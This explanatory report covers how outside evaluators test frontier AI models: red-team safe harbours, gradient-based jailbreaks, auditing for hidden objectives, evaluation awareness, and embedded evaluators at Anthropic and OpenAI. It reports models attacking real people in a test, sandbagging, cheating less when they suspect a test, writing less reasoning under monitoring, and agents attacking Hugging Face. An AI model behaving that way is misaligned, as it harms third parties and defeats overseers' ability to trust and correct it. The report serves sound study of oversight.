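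Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most accounts. An artist who showed that its system had a "visual plagiarism problem" lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the bans cost the artist hundreds of dollars. Losing an account can also stop a researcher's unrelated work with the same model. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers respond by studying milder problems or by telling only close contacts what they have found. These observations come from the team's conversations with people who went ahead with such research, so they can't show how many others the rules deterred.

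Researchers in the United States also have two laws to consider. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who use a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner permits. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Longpre and colleagues' examples of researchers who faced legal threats under these laws come from computer security, not AI safety. But in its copyright dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI had already argued that the newspaper's probing of its models amounted to hacking.

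In 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the US Copyright Office, refused to exempt AI researchers from Section 1201. But according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which supported the researchers' case, the Copyright Office concluded that three common techniques do not in themselves violate the section: writing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and evading limits on how fast a user can send requests.

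A researcher threatened under Section 1201 could now point to that conclusion. But it offers no defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and does not require any company to restore an account. Breaking encryption to study bias or another problem outside security probably remains illegal.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily offer researchers a safe harbour, with both legal and technical protections. On the legal side, the company promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its published rules. It also treats the testing as authorised access and waives any terms of service that would forbid it. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Anthropic and Meta were under their policies at the time. The promise covers only civil lawsuits, because a company cannot grant immunity from criminal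 law. This limit matters most for image generators, since requesting some kinds of image may be a crime whatever the motive.

A researcher with that promise could still lose an account, so the proposal also includes technical protections. The company would commit not to penalise accounts for good-faith research, and to explain suspensions, hear appeals and restore access after a mistake. It could let universities or non-profits approve researchers, who would query the model through keys that the company can trace to the institution. Or it could keep control of access and submit disputed suspensions to an independent reviewer.

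In return, researchers would take on duties borrowed from computer security. They would test only the systems the company has listed and avoid harming users or disrupting services. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would promptly report any flaw to the company and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so the company could fix it before attackers learned of it.

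Many developers already run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, but these have mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. They often excluded prompts that make a chatbot produce hate speech. The proposal would extend protection to any output the company's own rules prohibit.

Criminals might claim to be researchers to gain protection, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling the two apart is difficult. They argue that protection should depend on what people do, and that anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. To make checking easier, researchers could register their names, account keys, topics and timetable in advance. If the company's monitoring software flagged an unregistered account, the company could suspend it as before. If it flagged a registered account, the company would compare the account's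 activity with the registered plan and, if still in doubt, contact the researcher's institution.

This answer is convincing for most testing, such as for bias or misinformation. It is weaker for the most dangerous information, because withdrawing protection afterwards does not take back weapon instructions that someone has already obtained. Registration also favours people at recognised institutions, so the artist who exposed Midjourney's problem might not have qualified. Longpre and colleagues concede that the trade-off between wider research and misuse needs more evidence.

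### Which companies offer protection

The proposal had some effect before its publication in March 2024. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers reported the results. It made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary by some of the proposal's authors. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and Inflection and Midjourney offered no safe harbour.

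More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Several of the same researchers wrote it, drawing on their earlier review of seven companies rather than a new survey.

HackerOne, a security company whose customers invite outsiders to test their systems, tried to standardise legal protection for researchers in 2026. Its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor gives companies a ready-made statement that they authorise responsible testing of their AI systems and will not take legal action against the testers. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* reports that HackerOne released a similar statement for ordinary software almost four years earlier, which the company says is widely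 used. A common text would spare researchers from interpreting a different policy for each developer. But it protects them only at companies that adopt it, and MSSP Alert's article named no AI developer that had done so.

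## What does deeper access reveal that querying does not?

A researcher who only queries a model can't rule out rare failures and often can't tell why the model behaves as it does. Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that such limits make black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit, and much of the later debate about access starts from that paper. When it appeared, voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mainly on queries, as far as was publicly known.

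One objection to testing a model by querying alone is that testers can't examine a product's filters separately from its model. Another is that developers who know the test questions can train the model to answer those well and leave the underlying flaw in place. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match what produced the answers.

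Casper and colleagues also argue that evaluators who have a model's weights can mount stronger attacks. They can calculate the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the chance of a harmful reply, and use it to guide their search for effective attacks. Someone limited to queries has to guess, or estimate the gradient from many replies. Gradient-based attacks on language models often produce apparent gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. Researchers had already attacked GPT-4 and Claude 2 effectively by using an open model to build such strings and then trying them on the closed models.

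Black-box access also has advantages, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The same methods work whatever the model's internal design, and the developer runs fewer risks. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than looking at its source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Whether queries are enough depends on what an evaluator is trying to find out.

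### What evaluators learn from each kind of access

Access to token probabilities makes measurements more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70 per cent of the time. A tester who sees only the model's answers has to ask many times to estimate that figure, but one who can see the probabilities can read it directly. This works best when the model answers immediately. If it reasons at length first, the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning, so the tester still has to collect many samples.

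According to Charnock and colleagues, raw reasoning text can help evaluators distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a real lack of ability. For example, a model that gets a chemistry question wrong after pages of muddled calculation probably can't solve it, while one that works out the right answer and then gives a different one is holding back.

However, a model's reasoning text isn't a reliable record of why it acted. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation. In its reasoning, the model frequently concluded on invalid grounds that the targets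 were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who took the reasoning at face value might have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake.

Models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest tests, describes GPT-6 Astra solving mathematics problems without written working. AISI estimates that the hardest of these would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests could only solve problems this way that would take such a student six minutes. As this ability grows, evaluators can learn less from models' written reasoning.

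Testing a version without safeguards shows how much of a product's safety comes from protections that someone might bypass. If that version gives full instructions for making a pathogen and the product gives none, the product's safety depends entirely on its refusal training and filters, so evaluators should concentrate on trying to break them. If neither version can give the instructions, the filters matter less.

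Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training only suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. This is a practical danger if a company lets customers fine-tune its model or if thieves obtain the weights. A failed attempt is less informative, because finding good fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months. Evaluators could save much of that time with the developer's training code.

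Earlier checkpoints help locate the cause of a behaviour. If a model starts to flatter users only after post-training, the rewards used at that stage are the most likely cause. Finding this out requires a series of checkpoints, not a single early one.

Training data can show where a behaviour came from and what a model might know. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child-abuse content, that others had overlooked. Evaluators with the data can also look for examples that attackers planted. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given evaluators more than a broad outline of its data, such as the topics it covered or left out.

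Deeper access lets an evaluator examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An evaluator who can only query the model can compare its answers to many self-described conservatives and liberals, but may miss the one subject on which the answers differ. Access to the activations also lets the evaluator train a probe, a small program that predicts from them which kind of user the model is talking to. If no probe can do this accurately, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers. However, a probe may fail because it is a poor one, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that it changes the answers.

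### Can outsiders find a hidden goal?

The most direct test of deeper access is an auditing game, in which some researchers give a model a hidden flaw and others try to find it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). A team with the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, but the team that could only query the model through its API did not.

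The researchers knew the goal was there, so the team that could only query the model missed something real. This is a great advantage over an ordinary audit, where nobody knows the right answer. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so its success alone doesn't show which mattered. If the data contained clear traces of the goal, reading it carefully might have been enough. The result also partly reflects the teams' skill and luck.

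Finding a planted goal differs from auditing a commercial model. Players in such a game know there is something to find, so they keep looking, whereas auditors have to decide when to stop and might mistake a harmless quirk for a hidden purpose. A goal that emerged by accident during training might also leave fewer traces in the data than one researchers put there. Success in the game is therefore good evidence that deeper access can help, but it doesn't establish how often an audit of a real product would succeed.

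Researchers have tried to compare methods more systematically in later games. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent investigates by questioning a chat model from a fictional company, sometimes alongside a baseline model. An automated investigator can repeat the search with different tools, which makes it easier to separate the value of a tool from the skill of a team. The agent is still told that someone has planted a misaligned behaviour. In December 2025, UK AISI used a game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

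The advantage of deeper access isn't always large. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison by Parrack and colleagues, in which deception detectors that used a model's internal activity did only slightly better than those that read the text.

### Models that recognise a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says black-box results show how a system behaves in practice. That holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and recent models can increasingly tell when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

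In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's own tests, AI agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. But suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, evaluators will measure a failure rate of 0.4 per cent, which is 10 per cent of the remaining 4 per cent. Running more trials would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

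Experiments suggest that a model's reasoning about being tested can substantially affect its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes work with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of the company's o3 model partway through a task. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions, a measure of hidden misbehaviour, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. Customers can't normally edit a closed model's reasoning in this way.

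Outsiders can do a cruder version with queries alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The task gave the model a tempting chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 and 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the other tasks designed as traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. Overall, it seemed to exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, the trap tasks alone would have made the model look far more honest than it was.

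Evaluators need access to a model's internal activity to tell whether it suspects a test without saying so. A prompt can show how the model behaves when told it is being tested, but not whether it already suspected this. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found unvoiced awareness of testing in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for voiced awareness. A later Anthropic method, which translates internal activity into readable text, showed signs of unvoiced awareness 16 per cent of the time.

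For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic later scored how often the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how much less to trust the audit.

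Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and reran the evaluations. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools whenever a developer uses them internally. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from this access, but without such tools outsiders can't check how far a model's good behaviour depends on signals that it is being tested.

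Evaluation awareness doesn't weaken bad results in the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model claims in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. Mythos 5 made this claim while it was attacking real people.

### How much access is enough?

Developers often resist deeper access because of trade secrets and privacy, and a later section explains how evaluators can examine a model without leaking it. Developers also object that each further level of access may add less than the one before. Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying access, data and computing power together. Access ranged from the model's output alone to more and more layers of its internal activity. Data meant the number of queries or recorded replies available to the auditor, not the model's training data. Computing power meant the size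 of the probe the auditor trained. The researchers trained probes for each combination, ran each one 64 times with different random settings, and plotted which combinations performed equally well.

They began with bias, measured as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and found that extra access reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was fairly large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them.

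Next, the researchers simulated a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They scored each probe by how often it would rate a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Detecting the dishonesty required more than the model's final prediction. An auditor who saw only that prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and the last layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, the closest to the input, added another 0.05.

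The last task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. On the same scale, the layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data didn't fully make up for missing access:

| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
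| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

A developer could fairly cite the lie-detection results against handing over a whole model, since one layer gave nearly all the benefit. But most outside evaluators don't get even one layer, so many of them haven't reached the point of diminishing returns. The pattern also varied. Deeper layers kept adding useful information for Mistral, one of the four models, and in the dishonest-developer test the first layer helped after the middle one had not. An auditor can't know in advance which pattern a new model will follow.

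The lie detectors also did much worse outside the situation they were trained on, in which the instructions told the model to deceive. On other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data often made this worse, and so did more access for some kinds of lie, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to the original setting. Someone looking for unprompted deception in a commercial model would face this harder problem and would have no labelled set of its lies to train on.

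Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks can't represent every audit, and two of theirs used very small models. They didn't test access to weights, training data or fine-tuning. Their findings give good reason to match access to the purpose of an audit, but don't show that queries can replace fine-tuning when the aim is to find a suppressed ability.

### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the phrase "appropriate access" but doesn't define it in detail, so companies that promise it to evaluators could mean very different things. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it and time to evaluate it.

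- **AL1** gives evaluators queries, checkpoints, raw reasoning text, versions without safety training and the ability to switch filters off. They also learn the system prompt, the broad subjects in the training data and how the safeguards work, and have at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues suggest this for minor updates and low-risk models.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses, along with a detailed description of the company's own tests. The minimum time stays the same. This might suit a model with a significant jump in ability.
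- **AL3** adds full access to internal activity and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports. Evaluators have more than 20 business days. It might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

Charnock and colleagues thought that companies could already offer AL2, but they regarded AL3 as experimental and knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Four months later, Apollo Research asked for access to models' internal activity by default wherever evaluators might reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness. Recent evidence suggests this would cover most frontier models, so the two proposals differ considerably in practice.

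The levels make an evaluator's report easier to interpret, because "AL1" is much more informative than "external testing". They also discourage companies from offering plenty of one resource to make up for a lack of another. For example, a complete description of the training data is a poor substitute for white-box access for finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, and extra access is of little use to an evaluator without time to use it.

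### How long evaluators have had before a release

The European code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks and methods of evaluation. Published testing times have usually been shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the times that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did most of the research, with human spot checks and corrections, and many releases are missing because nobody published their testing times.

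| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
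| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 came closest to the European guideline, since METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026, half the recommended minimum.

Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually only use existing tools to find obvious problems. Evaluators on that schedule rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, and the white-box methods that might deal with evaluation awareness take even longer. Developers have some reason to keep testing short, because a long evaluation takes up staff time and can delay a release. If the company keeps training the model during a long evaluation, evaluators may also end up testing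 something quite different from the finished product.

Apollo Research ran into this limit with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

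## What have evaluators working inside AI companies been able to find and publish?

Apollo Research might have completed its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 with more time, but the model was then less than two weeks from release. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during this internal use. A model with aims of its own might start running copies of itself without the company's knowledge or tamper with the training of its successor, and an evaluator who arrives just before the public release is too late to prevent either.

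The danger also depends on how the company handles the model. Two companies could use identical models to write their code, but one might monitor every session and investigate each alarm while the other leaves some teams' sessions unmonitored. The second company runs a greater risk, but querying the models would not reveal the difference. Evaluation awareness is another reason Apollo Research wants to work inside AI companies.

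Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators inside the company could watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, talk to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Apollo Research, which stood to gain from such access, had argued for it, and Anthropic accepted much of that argument even though it would have to give up some secrecy.

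### METR's report on four companies

METR tried part of this approach in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The pilot led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI was improving. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model, so it could repeat the exercise at regular intervals without waiting for a release. It tentatively plans another round for late 2026.

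METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its confidential information METR could use in public, and METR wrote one public report on all four. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents did not have the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

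The companies had no right to approve the public report, although under some earlier arrangements METR had needed a company's approval before publishing an evaluation. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits and additions in response to their comments.

METR openly describes the concessions it made to companies in its pilot. Until a company had approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw, even after reading an unfavourable private report, without the public learning that it had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out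 unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question. METR says that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced these choices.

In return, METR got more direct access to confidential information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had before. But the report is of limited use to a customer or regulator who wants to know which of the four companies manages its agents best.

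### The Hugging Face attack and the September pledges

The case for placing evaluators inside AI companies became stronger after autonomous AI systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that details of the attack shook the field. Apollo Research points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test models, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. METR investigated the incident and published a report on 26 August. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the problem sooner, but only with access to the relevant systems and their records.

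In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay calling on every frontier AI company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

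Outside experts replied within a week. The AI Evaluator Forum is a coalition that includes METR, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 18 September it published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

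- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own them, govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board and publish their evidence. Any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
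- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that they won't lose because of them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant staff. Exceptions should protect the data of customers and other third parties.

The letter's signatories include staff of METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and both organisations have since negotiated places inside AI companies. The letter was therefore partly a first step in those negotiations. But many other signatories are university researchers, and the letter also asks for more public transparency and wider access for independent researchers, which embedded evaluators can't replace.

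### What METR found at Anthropic

On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better.

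METR's access followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, to close the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company could not veto their conclusions.

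METR had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do more of the research, progress could become very fast and leave little time to deal with safety problems. AI researchers call the extreme case, in which AI builds more powerful AI by itself, recursive self-improvement.

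Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR carried out its assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, until 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and how employees used AI. METR also saw Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

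The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

This figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 is presumably too high.

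After weighing this and the confidential evidence, METR concluded that the pace at which Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks had probably doubled, compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff on the assessment shared this judgement.

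METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the causes simply add together, an 80 per cent share means that Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help, rather than 2 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

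Access to unreleased models changed what the evaluators could conclude. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that there was a single jump, with the Mythos models, and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of newer internal models rule out that interpretation. The result also seems to have surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evaluators were probably not just confirming what they already believed. Cotra concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed the acceleration threshold in its own safety policy.

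The assessment is a weaker test of whether an embedded evaluator can publish findings the company strongly disputes, because Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

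METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR couldn't always describe clearly what was missing, because some descriptions would have revealed the redacted information. Mowshowitz reports that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers know METR saw no obstacle to further acceleration but can't check which bottlenecks it considered.

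The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR says the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. With a single measurement, readers would only have to trust METR to report the number correctly. Here they also have to trust its judgement on a question that experts might answer differently.

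In the four-company pilot, METR had found no important redactions beyond those noted in the report. The change probably came about because METR examined Anthropic in more depth. Data on how a company trains its models and how much computing power it uses at each stage are useful for judging acceleration, but they are also what a competitor would most like to know. If so, more access may make the published conclusions better informed but harder for the public to check.

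On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White defended the redactions on the grounds that the information is highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and declined to give the committee either the full report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

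Anthropic's defence has some merit. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, and publishing methods that help competitors go faster would work against that. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. The defence is also a weaker reason for withholding material from a parliamentary committee than from the public, since the committee might have read the report in confidence. White does not discuss that option in the letter. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report, and supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

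### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, after Altman's promise but before OpenAI's programme began, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

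OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

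The public accounts don't settle who is right. The two sides' claims are partly compatible, since someone whose job includes talking to METR could still break a rule about what to share. Whatever happened, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an outside evaluator, which makes the rules for such conversations more important.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with its own task. None had published results by early December, so for now readers can judge only the terms.

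Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and access to researchers. Apollo Research will publish two reports, which will include an account of the questions it could not assess.

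METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. It can sample checkpoints from the run and study records of what the model did and which alarms it set off. Within those limits, METR will choose its own priorities. OpenAI also intends to have METR assess its monitoring systems.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter and narrower project. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks to review some of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI staff use, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access and will report its requests and OpenAI's decisions. It says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.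 The two organizations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Outside research can make training safer, but it may do little to hold OpenAI to account and is different from an independent assessment.

OpenAI has pre-approved certain employees to speak with Apollo Research. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently.

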